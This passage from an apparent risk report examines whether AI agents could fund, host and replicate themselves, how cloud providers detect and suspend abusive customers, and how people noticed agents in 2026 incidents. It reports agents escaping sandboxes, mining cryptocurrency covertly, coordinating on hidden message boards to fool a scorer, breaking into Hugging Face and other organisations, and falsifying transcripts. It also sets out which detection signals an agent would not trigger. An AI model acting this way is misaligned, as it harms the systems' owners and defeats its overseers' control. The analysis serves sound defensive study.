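A wallet solves only the payment problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of both fields, calls it a common misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The wallet lets the agent pay without a person approving each transaction, but whoever administers the server can still switch the agent off. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that shutting down the server can disable an agent that depends on a single host or an account tied to an identity, however much money the agent has. They expect agents to respond by spreading across several hosts. A seller that takes cryptocurrency may also ask for identity documents.

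Qu and colleagues conclude that central control affects how common such agents become but does not prevent them from existing. That seems right, so the value of strict checks at large providers depends on the question being asked. Whether one copy could rent one server depends on the most lenient seller, while whether an agent could assemble thousands of GPUs depends on the total capacity, prices and reliability of all the lenient sellers. Suppose these sellers had 2,000 suitable GPUs between them and other customers were using 1,800. An agent that no other seller would accept could rent at most 200, unless the sellers bought more or it outbid another customer.

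Neither *Self-Sovereign Agent* nor *The Agent Economy* measures that capacity. Their examples show that some sellers do little checking, so identity checks would not stop every agent. Whether an agent could grow large by using those sellers remains unproven.

### Whether an agent could pay its own way

An agent that finds a willing seller still has to pay it every week. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign if it can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources without continuing human participation. They treat it as self-funding when its expected revenue over a period at least covers its costs:

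expected revenue ≥ running the model + outside tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

They think such agents are possible in the near term, but grant that the difficulty of breaking even helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, considers such agents inevitable. In an essay on his site Hyperdimensional, he argues that the cost of computing is the only limit on replication that comes from the technology itself, and that people will have to create most of the others.

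Ball expects some agents to take small online jobs and bid against each other until the work barely covers their costs. He therefore guesses that many would turn to crime, which can pay better, though he says he is highly uncertain how much crime to expect and how many agents the market could support. His argument about wages also implies that if new copies compete for the same jobs as the old ones, copying stops being profitable once the price of the work falls to the cost of running the model.

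There is limited evidence on how much agents can earn, and it mostly suggests that they earn little. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects on which a leading agent succeeded only 2.5% of the time. That figure is from 2025, and newer agents may do considerably better. They also cite a developer's own account of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. For comparison, they cite an AI company's claim that its model can run for about $1 an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use.

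On those numbers, the blogging agent would have $32 a week left to cover tools, fees and failures. The developer reported the income and the vendor reported the cost, so both had a reason to choose flattering figures. The dollar an hour is also a poor guide to what an agent would pay to run its own weights. The Qwen model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 gigabytes, so it would need at least two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting two would cost $672 a week at an assumed $2 per GPU per hour.

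Several agents could share that bill, because one machine can answer many requests at once. An agent could also run only when it had paid work, and Qu and colleagues argue that being profitable in a narrow field or for short periods would be enough. But all the agents sharing a server would stop if its owner closed the account.

On a platform called iLands, agents already have to earn money to pay for their own computing power. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports in *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för "överlevnad"* that 173 of them had gone dormant by September 2026 because they had run out of money. One agent, Wren, offered a local newspaper a 700-word article for $75. According to its log, on 29 September it had earned nothing and had enough money for five more days. Another agent had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20.

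The company behind iLands claimed more than 89,000 agents in early October, but that count and the 173 come from different dates, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable failure rate. The number of agents that covered their costs would be much more informative.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon got a little further in a late 2026 test. The Vietnamese news site Soha reported in *Chủ nhân giả vờ qua đời, Gemini AI tự mở ví tiền* that a tester left the model on a virtual computer with a letter saying its owner had died. The model entered online contests and won two prizes worth about $3 each, the first after roughly 30 hours, and ended up with about $5.52. At a dollar an hour, 30 hours would have cost $30, and the real bill was probably higher because the agent used more than 40 sub-agents. Some of its backup services stopped working when a Google Cloud payment failed. Nobody appears to have verified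 the account independently.

On this evidence, a typical agent of 2026 can't pay for itself through honest work, but the typical agent may be the wrong one to look at. If 999 agents in 1,000 ran out of money and the last earned enough to pay for two copies of itself, its copies could keep multiplying until they ran short of customers or somebody stopped them. Averages from iLands would hide that case. The examples also leave out income from crime, which Ball considers the more likely source of high earnings. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face doesn't help settle the matter because, as Ball notes, the agents never tried to obtain replacement computing power.

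### When a person has already passed the check

All these obstacles shrink if a person lends the agent an account. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, gives a harmless example. Alice asks her agent to set up a copy of itself on a cloud provider. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login details to create a server and install the copy. The provider sees an order from an existing customer whose card works, so it has no reason to ask for anything new.

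The copy in this example consists of the agent's software and the files that describe its personality and memory. In a discussion of the essay, its author expects early agents like this to send requests to a commercial model instead of running their own. They would avoid the cost of GPUs but, like any copy made of scaffolding alone, would depend on the company that runs the model. The author expects more of these agents to run a model themselves as open models improve.

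Payment companies are making this sort of delegation easier for ordinary reasons. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) lists products that let agents buy things for consumers through existing card networks or bank accounts. Qu and colleagues mention a website where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world, so a helper might not know what the work was for. Others would help knowingly. Ball has met people, some of them well funded, who told him that they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents.

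A KYC check is still of some use in these cases because the provider knows whose account it is and can contact Alice, and the police can find her if the agent commits a crime. This works well when the owner is careless and has no wish to protect the agent, but less well when the owner released it deliberately, although the prospect of being identified may deter some people. If a willing person is involved, a risk estimate should therefore give much less weight to an identity check that would stop an unaided agent.

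Some agents would not need to buy anything. According to Albeu, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be most likely in a setting already built to run powerful models. Inside an AI company, the servers and software are already in place, and the company pays the bill. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian article from December 2026, similarly says that when an agent takes over other people's machines, the owners pay the bill.

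Those machines need not be expensive. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which a small model got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be months away from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. The spread would probably be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days. An agent that spread this way would not depend on a seller who could refuse its order or suspend its account.

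## How cloud providers detect abuse and shut customers down

Cloud providers look for abuse for as long as an account is open, so a customer who passes the sign-up checks can still lose the account later. One of their main targets is illicit cryptocurrency mining. Miners run calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with coins. Illicit miners have to get computing power from companies that would refuse it if they knew its purpose, as a replicating agent would. This makes illicit mining the closest human precedent for such an agent, and security teams have published figures on it.

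### From a signal to a suspension

The details vary by provider. Google Cloud describes its process in its *Project suspension guidelines* and other help pages. A project is the unit in which a customer groups its servers and data.

1. Software notices unusual use, spending or network traffic, or somebody outside the company reports a problem. Google has a public form for such reports.
2. Software or an employee decides that the signal looks like a known kind of abuse. Google uses algorithms to find projects that host malware, for example.
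3. Google notifies the project's owner, who must fix the violation immediately.
4. If the owner doesn't fix it, Google may suspend the project. Everything running in it stops, and the owner loses access.
5. The owner can appeal. Google Cloud wants an appeal to explain what caused the problem, what the owner has done about it, whether it was intentional and whether somebody had broken into the project.
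6. After nine months of suspension, Google marks the project for deletion. Full deletion follows about 30 days later.

Google may also suspend a customer's billing account for missed payments or suspected fraud, which stops everything attached to the account. To restore it, the customer may have to submit documents or enter a verification code, even if sign-up required no such identity check.

People take part at several stages. Microsoft's staff review requests for more computing power, some of which require a support ticket. At Google, incomplete appeals often go to manual review, and appeals sometimes take up to three weeks, according to *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, by a community manager who posts as ErikaB (2026). This delay is hard on genuine businesses, but it may also keep an abuser who appeals offline for weeks. A language model could easily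 write a plausible appeal, but an agent would probably find it harder to supply any documents the provider requests.

### What the signals can tell apart

No single signal identifies an AI agent. Each one picks out certain behaviour, which some legitimate customers share:

| Signal | Abuse it catches well | Legitimate customers who look similar | An agent running a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
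| Sudden rise in use or spending | A stolen account that the thief uses as fast as possible | A company launching a product; a program stuck in a loop | Visible if it takes over a small customer's account |
| Departure from the account's habits | A stolen account | A company starting its first AI project | Visible in a stolen account; a new account has no habits |
| Traffic to known harmful addresses | Mining; known malware | Few | Nothing to see unless it also mines or uses known malware |
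| Complaints from outside | Phishing, spam and attacks on other machines | Customers whose own accounts intruders have misused | Nothing to see until it harms or annoys somebody |
| Failed payments | Stolen cards; unpaid bills | A customer whose card has expired | Nothing to see while it pays |

Microsoft described the second kind of signal in a report from about 2023 on cryptocurrency mining in hijacked accounts. In one attack, the intruders created large numbers of GPU machines over three hours. The hijacked user accounts had never created a machine before, nobody at the victim organisation had used GPUs, and the machines were in regions where the organisation did not normally operate. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, but together they looked very unlike the customer's past behaviour.

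A connection to a mining pool, a service that combines miners' computing power, is a much clearer sign. Microsoft calls it a strong indication of a break-in, because few business customers have any reason to contact a mining pool.

Running a language model produces no such sign. An agent that rented two GPUs, downloaded a large model file and kept the model busy all day would look much like a start-up running a chatbot, which is a normal use of rented GPUs. To tell the two apart, a provider would have to know who was sending requests to the model and why, which usually means looking at the customer's data. If the agent ran only its scaffolding on the server and sent its requests to a commercial model, the provider would see only an ordinary small machine exchanging encrypted messages with a well-known AI company.

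Ordinary software can also set off false alarms. In the forum post *Project repeatedly suspended*, a user reports that Google suspended a hobby project four times, apparently because a program that processed data in chunks of one to two hours resembled cryptocurrency mining. In another post, *Project suspended for "Abuse Policy Violation" due to n8n testing loop*, a company says it lost access after a fault made its chatbot software send requests repeatedly. Neither account is verified, but an agent that works around the clock and retries failed steps could plausibly trigger the same alarms, even if it looked like a legitimate customer.

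### How fast miners start and how much they take

In 2021, SC Magazine reported on Google's analysis of 50 recently compromised cloud machines. Intruders used 86% of them to mine cryptocurrency, and in 58% of cases they downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds. Google concluded that it was nearly impossible for a person to step in that quickly, and recommended automated responses for anyone who could not avoid running a vulnerable system.

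Amazon Web Services (AWS) recorded a similar pace in a campaign that began in November 2025. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* says the attackers used stolen login details and had miners running within 10 minutes of getting in. They created 14 groups of machines, each set to grow to as many as 999, and sometimes more than 50 clusters of a second type. GuardDuty, AWS's monitoring service, flagged logins from an unusual network and location, commands that were unusual for the account and connections to known mining addresses. AWS engineers recognised a coordinated campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts.

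Detection times are harder to find. AWS says only that it alerted customers quickly, and Microsoft gives no figure. AWS sells GuardDuty, so it has a commercial reason to call the service highly effective. Mining may be detected sooner than the 10-day median for all intrusions, since the victim's bill grows by the hour, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

Victims' losses give a rough idea of how much computing power thieves obtain before somebody stops them. Microsoft saw attacks that ran up more than $300,000 in fees. One attack on USAID, the US foreign aid agency, ran up roughly $500,000 in charges, according to FedScoop's *Even the US government can fall victim to cryptojacking*.

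These sums are large enough to matter for a risk threshold. The invented operational threshold from earlier, 100 processors running for 30 days, comes to 72,000 processor-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed in the previous section, that would cost $144,000, less than a third of USAID's bill. But the size of a bill doesn't show how long the computing lasted. At the same price, a thief could run up $500,000 in three days with about 3,500 GPUs. The losses therefore suggest that intruders can get enough computing power to cross such a threshold, but not that they can keep 100 processors running for a month.

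Miners steal computing power because they would lose money if they paid for it. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* estimates that a criminal group called TeamTNT mined about $8,100 worth of cryptocurrency on hijacked machines while its victims were billed more than $430,000, or $53 for every dollar mined. The customer often bears this cost. Google's terms make customers responsible for charges that result from poorly secured accounts, so customers have a stronger reason than the provider to watch their spending.

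### More than 130,000 free accounts

Providers bear the cost when cryptocurrency miners exploit free trials, yet they still have trouble keeping miners out. In 2022, researchers at the security company Sysdig uncovered an operation called PurpleUrchin, which had more than 30 accounts on the software-sharing site GitHub, 2,000 on the hosting platform Heroku and 900 on a third service, Buddy. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, their report as republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, estimates that each free GitHub account cost the company $15 a month, and that accounts on the other services cost $7 to $10. At those rates, providers would lose more than $100,000 for every coin of the cryptocurrency Monero the group mined.

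The first investigation of the operation found fewer than 3,000 accounts. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts more than 130,000 across several services, including 100,723 on Heroku. Some of the difference may come from accounts that the group opened later, but outside researchers can evidently miss most of an operation like this one.

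Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019, more than three years before its exposure in October 2022. It is less confident about when the mining operation began, which it puts in early 2020. The group continued after it was exposed, and its account creation on GitHub peaked that November at three to five new accounts a minute. At that rate around the clock, it would have opened 4,300 to 7,200 accounts a day.

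These figures show how long the operation lasted, but individual accounts may have lasted for very different lengths of time. Unit 42 says that the group tried to use as much processor time as possible before losing access, so the group probably expected its accounts to be closed. Even if a provider closed every account within a day, the number of abusive accounts would not fall if the group opened new ones just as fast. For an agent that depended on free accounts, the rate of closures would matter only relative to the rate of openings.

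Free accounts would be much less useful to an agent running its own language model than they are to a miner. Mining splits into small independent calculations, so thousands of weak machines can do the work of a powerful one. The Qwen model that Palisade's agents installed needs large GPUs with a fast connection between them. Free accounts generally offer a small share of an ordinary processor, and even 100,000 of them combined could not practically run that model. They would be more useful to copies of an agent that consist only of scaffolding.

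### How an agent would differ from a miner

Microsoft notes that miners on stolen accounts have to create machines very quickly for an attack to be profitable, which produces unusual patterns over short periods. An agent trying only to keep running would have less reason to rush and would need far fewer machines at first, so it might never create the burst of activity that led to the miners' detection in Microsoft's and AWS's cases.

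Providers' rules also give them less basis for shutting down a language model than a cryptocurrency miner. Google requires prior written approval for mining, so it has grounds to act when it detects unapproved mining. Running a language model breaks no rule, so the provider would have to find a separate violation, such as a false identity, a stolen card or an attack on someone else's computer.

GuardDuty alerts the customer, and Google notifies the project's owner. This works when the customer is the victim of a theft, because a company that learns of $20,000 in unexplained charges will want the machines shut down. But if an agent opened the account itself, or a person deliberately lent it one, the warning would go to the agent or its accomplice. The provider would then have to act on its own judgement, with no victim to confirm that something was wrong.

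Cases of mining in hijacked accounts therefore probably make abuse detection look stronger than it would be against an agent with its own paid account. Even mining can be hard to spot. In a later post about attacks on student and pay-as-you-go accounts, Microsoft's experts wrote that intruders blended in with legitimate activity well enough to frequently evade basic detection. The published cases also include only miners that somebody noticed, so the number who went undetected is unknown.

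An agent would be easier to stop in some ways, because it would run into providers' limits on GPU orders and would have to keep paying or stealing. If it could not earn enough and turned to theft, it would produce the same signals as a cryptocurrency miner on a hijacked account.

A stolen key for a commercial model is perhaps a better comparison than mining. In a forum post titled *Appeal* (2026), an independent developer says that a key to Google's Gemini models was exposed on a public web page for a few hours. Spending rose from at most $5 a day to about $1,924 overnight, and Google suspended the project. If the developer's own report is accurate, the suspension cut off both the thief and a customer whose only mistake was leaking the key.

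That theft was easy to notice because the jump was nearly 400 times the usual daily maximum. A single agent could cost much less. At the $1 an hour that one AI company claimed for its model, an agent running all day would spend $24, an increase that a growing app might also cause.

### An agent that mined during training

An AI agent has triggered the same alarms as a person mining cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the training of ROME, an agent built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The tasks included writing and running code, and ROME did them in sandboxes whose network access the team's software was supposed to restrict.

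The team first learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. They met urgently. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The team at first treated this as an ordinary security incident, caused by either a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team also saw in the model's logs that the agent itself had started the actions that led to the traffic.

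The team concluded from this investigation that the agent had diverted GPUs from its training to mine cryptocurrency. In what the paper calls the most striking instance, the agent had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have allowed remote access. Neither action was requested in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks. The paper describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning on a tool-using agent. The team responded by building test scenarios with hidden security risks and training the model on examples of safe behaviour.

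Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to wider attention in March 2026. "Freed itself" overstates what the paper reports. The agent's actions reached beyond the sandbox, but the paper does not describe it copying its weights to outside machines, and the team could stop it by stopping the training. This makes it a case of an agent breaking out of a test rather than running independently.

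*Let It Flow* says that the first sign of the unexpected behaviour came from security monitoring, not from the training data. A sandbox test without this kind of firewall would have missed it. But the team could identify the cause only because it could match network alerts to a detailed record of everything the agent had done. A cloud provider has no such record for an outside customer. It would have seen the traffic and probably concluded, as the team first did, that an intruder had broken in.

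The agent's mining was also unusually easy to detect. If it had used the spare GPUs to run a second language model instead, the traffic would not have matched a mining alarm, though probing the internal network might still have set off other alarms. The paper doesn't say how long the mining lasted, how much the agent mined or how much time passed between the first violation and the first alert. It therefore shows that detection is possible but doesn't provide a detection rate for use in a risk estimate.

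### What a suspension stops and what it leaves

Once a provider decides to act, it can stop a very large customer within minutes. On 19 May 2026 Google mistakenly suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. Railway says it spends about $2 million a month with Google, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again, cuts off $2m/month customer without warning*. In Railway's *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) attribute the suspension to an automated action that affected many Google customers, none of whom received an individual warning first.

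Railway regained access 19 minutes after its first alarm, with help from a Google account manager. But its machines stayed off, and the disks, servers and network had to be restored separately, so the outage lasted about eight hours. An ordinary customer without an account manager might have waited much longer for an answer. Mistakes like this are expensive for a provider, which limits how readily it can let software suspend customers on weak evidence.

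The incident also shows that a suspension can disrupt servers outside the provider's control. Railway's servers at Amazon and on its own hardware kept running, but they later became unreachable when they needed routing information from a system that Railway had kept at Google. Copies of an agent's scaffolding on several hosts would have the same weakness if they all sent requests through one account with an AI company, but not if each ran the model weights itself.

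If an agent's weights are published, losing a server might set it back by little more than the time it takes to find another and reinstall the model. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy once they had a target. The loss would be greater if the server held the only copy of the agent's memory, its money, or weights not available elsewhere. The provider also keeps a suspended project's data for months before deleting it, so investigators may be able to learn how the agent worked and where its other copies were.

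Suspension also depends on whether the provider is willing to act. Some hosting firms, which security researchers call bulletproof hosts, ignore complaints and even advertise that they do. They differ from the lenient sellers in the previous section, which ask for little at sign-up but may still respond promptly when somebody reports an attack. The victim of an attack from a bulletproof host has to report it instead to the data centre that houses the machines, the network operators that connect them or the police.

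Each of those steps takes time, and they take longer when several countries are involved. If the break-ins on Palisade's four rented machines had been real, a complaint to one hosting company could not have removed every copy, and a court order in one country would not automatically have bound a host in another. Police and companies sometimes coordinate across borders against botnets (networks of hijacked computers), but they generally must first locate the machines.

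Bulletproof hosts have little reason to buy expensive GPUs, because the spam and phishing sites they serve run on cheap, ordinary servers. An agent might use such a host to run scaffolding or store files but still need a mainstream provider, or somebody else's hardware, to run a large model. The amount of suitable computing power these hosts have is unknown, and it would largely determine whether an agent shut out by mainstream providers could keep more than a few copies of itself running.

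## How people noticed and stopped agents in the incidents of 2026

A cloud provider monitors its own customers, but an agent can also get into a system whose owner has never dealt with it. This happened several times in 2026, and the outcome often depended on how people responded. Nobody planned the incidents to test this, but they are more realistic than a sandbox because most of the people affected did not expect AI agents.

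The largest incident began in tests at OpenAI and spread to the AI hub Hugging Face. The others involved three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, people contacted by agents that AISI was testing, a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the website of Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI progress.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

On 8 July, OpenAI began a round of tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging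 Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for clues about how to fool the benchmark's automated scorer.

Accounts differ on when the attack began because they count from different events. OpenAI's technical report says that agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, between 11 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own report, counts from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents were escaping from OpenAI's sandbox. That was still the evening of 8 July in California, so the two reports may be describing nearly the same moment. 11 July is the fairest date from which to measure how quickly Hugging Face noticed, because the agents had not entered its production systems before then.

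Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that software caught the intrusion first. The company uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise of security alerts, and several warnings together revealed the break-in. Staff cut the intruders' network access, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face therefore took about two days to notice the intrusion, much less than the 10-day median detection time cited by Air and colleagues.

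Two days was still too slow to prevent most of the damage. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but they were ranked too low and nobody connected them in time. 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

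Hugging Face's monitoring exposed the agents, but only after they had taken control of many of their targets. This is relevant to Jamieson O'Reilly's argument that monitoring would make agents like Palisade's look far less scary.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. It published its disclosure on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, as the moment OpenAI realised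 that its own agents were the attacker. Alibaba's team had also first suspected an outside intruder in the ROME case.

Hugging Face and the agents' developer identified the attacker by comparing evidence. If the agents had been running independently on rented servers, no developer would have had the rest of the evidence, and Hugging Face might still be looking.

### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

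OpenAI had seen warning signs well before July. Its report says that in May, agents began leaving each other notes on an internal server that was meant only to supply them with software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using this message board. On 26 June, agents took administrator-level control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and its message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

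The agents kept control for another eight days. Their activity overloaded the server late on 4 July. On 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had used. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and reached the internet again.

OpenAI took one day to notice the takeover of its server and nine days to end it. Responders had found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

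An earlier attempt on Hugging Face came to light only in September. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found traces of it. On 13 May, OpenAI agents had compromised two user accounts and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for ways in, but saw no sign that they had succeeded. OpenAI's August report had described an agent using somebody's exposed login token that day to look for a biology file, but the probing seemed to go further.

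Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught this behaviour in May. OpenAI's own account gives this view some support, because the model that did most of the attacking was trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. Closing both in May might have changed what it learned. But the events of early July suggest that repairing the server would not have been enough, because OpenAI did repair it and the agents found another way out almost as soon as testing resumed. Keeping the tests off until somebody understood the message board would probably have worked better.

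### What ended the attack and what it cost

The attack was already slowing when Hugging Face cut the intruders off. The agents' daily actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, according to noze's counts from Hugging Face's timeline. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified. The agents had also found little that would help them fool the scorer. The ordinary limits of a test run therefore helped stop the attack, and an independent agent would not have those limits.

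Cutting the connection worked because the models were running at OpenAI. The agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that fetched their instructions, so it was useless without a connection. If the weights had been on those machines, staff would have had to find and shut down the models as well.

OpenAI's own clean-up took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, the company believed it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version, apparently a legitimate research copy that was getting little traffic. OpenAI owned the hardware and could switch off anything on it, but still took nine days to find every version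 in use. A copy that an agent had deliberately hidden might have taken longer to find.

On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier attacking agents had left on OpenAI's package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Defenders who shut down an agent may therefore also need to remove what it left behind.

The public accounts describe the harm mostly as recovery work. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists, while its own staff worked around the clock. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, says that the company had to rebuild roughly a third of its systems, a figure that does not appear in Hugging Face's disclosure. The agents got into five datasets of solutions to cybersecurity challenges, but according to noze they did not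 affect the models and datasets that customers use. OpenAI rebuilt the affected part of its research infrastructure and stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of models derived from it.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that OpenAI's models also broke into four accounts on four publicly available services. They used a poorly secured program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not breached.

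Defenders also faced friction. Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but commercial models blocked many of the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own hardware. GLM-5.2 helped the team finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A smaller organisation without suitable hardware or expertise might have had to do much of that work by hand.

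### Intrusions found in old records

OpenAI's public admission on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had entered the production systems of an outside organisation, a different one each time. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the test environment, which should have been sealed off from the internet. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports six runs in all, four of which affected the same organisation.

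According to The State of AI, the earliest incidents dated from April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. Anthropic disclosed the intrusions on 30 July, presumably long after the runs had ended on their own.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find such rare events, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to search every run until it learned from OpenAI's case what to look for.

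Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Once published, the package could have stayed available after the agent stopped, until somebody took it down. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic temporarily halted training and strengthened its security procedures.

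The Medicare case was similar. An agent gained access to the Australian portal in June, and the access was discovered in August, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Until then, the government could not check what the agent had seen or close the route the agent had used. A victim's response can therefore depend on how quickly the finder reports an intrusion, as well as on how quickly someone finds it.

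Outside researchers found several other incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times mentions activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI employees did not learn that their AI was responsible until after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity.

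Searching old records has limits too, because an agent may have disguised or altered them. A simple search of Hugging Face's logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that a fuller analysis found, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Wijk and colleagues evaluated OpenAI transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them. The changes were small, and the agents' recorded reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. An agent that wanted to mislead investigators might have falsified more.

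### People who turned agents away or talked to them

In the clearest refusal, during AISI's 122 runs with open internet access, one person who received malicious code from an agent rejected it. That person was the maintainer of a software project and decided which contributions it accepted.

A refusal like this depends less on luck than catching an intruder does. A contribution has no effect until the maintainer approves it, so a maintainer who is busy or asleep delays the agent. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents could keep working for as long as nobody looked at the warnings. An agent's chances therefore depend a lot on whether its plan requires someone's approval or only has to go unnoticed.

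One rejection doesn't show how often maintainers would catch malicious code. Many projects depend on a few volunteers, and an agent can send a contribution to many such projects. People who received malicious files directly had no formal review to protect them.

On 20 October, when about 40 agents were involved in an incident at Epoch AI's website, the institute's staff opened a message line to them. A message line could at least get information from the agents, which blocking their connections cannot do. It might work on agents that strayed from a task because they misunderstood its limits. An agent trying to keep running would have good reason to lie or stay silent, so a message line is probably more useful for working out what is happening than for stopping it.

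### How long discovery took

The delays range from almost nothing to about four months. Where an account gives only the month, the delay is a range.

| Incident | First known unauthorised act | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | 13 May | An independent researcher, in September | About four months |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal server | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring, on 27 June | One day to notice; nine days to stop |
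| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July | About two days for the victim; nine for the developer |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | April, for the earliest | Anthropic's review of old runs, in late July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| An agent in AISI's tests submits malicious code | During the 122 runs | The project's maintainer, on review | None that mattered, because the project never accepted the code |
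| An agent enters the Medicare portal | June | August; the government heard in September | One to three months; two to four for the government |
| Agents at Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch AI's staff | Short enough for staff to open a message line |

The fast discoveries came from people or software already watching the affected system. In the slow cases, someone investigated afterwards, often because of another incident. Hugging Face's detection of the July attack led to OpenAI's disclosure, which led to Anthropic's review. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, several of the other cases might never have become known.

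The delays measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Hugging Face's two days is the time from a break-in to the victim's response. Anthropic's three to four months is the time from a break-in until the developer discovered it, after the agent had stopped. A later section considers how far such delays can stand in for removal rates.

### The cases nobody has found

Somebody found each of these incidents. Unless discovery is very reliable, there will be others that nobody has found, and those would have the longest delays.

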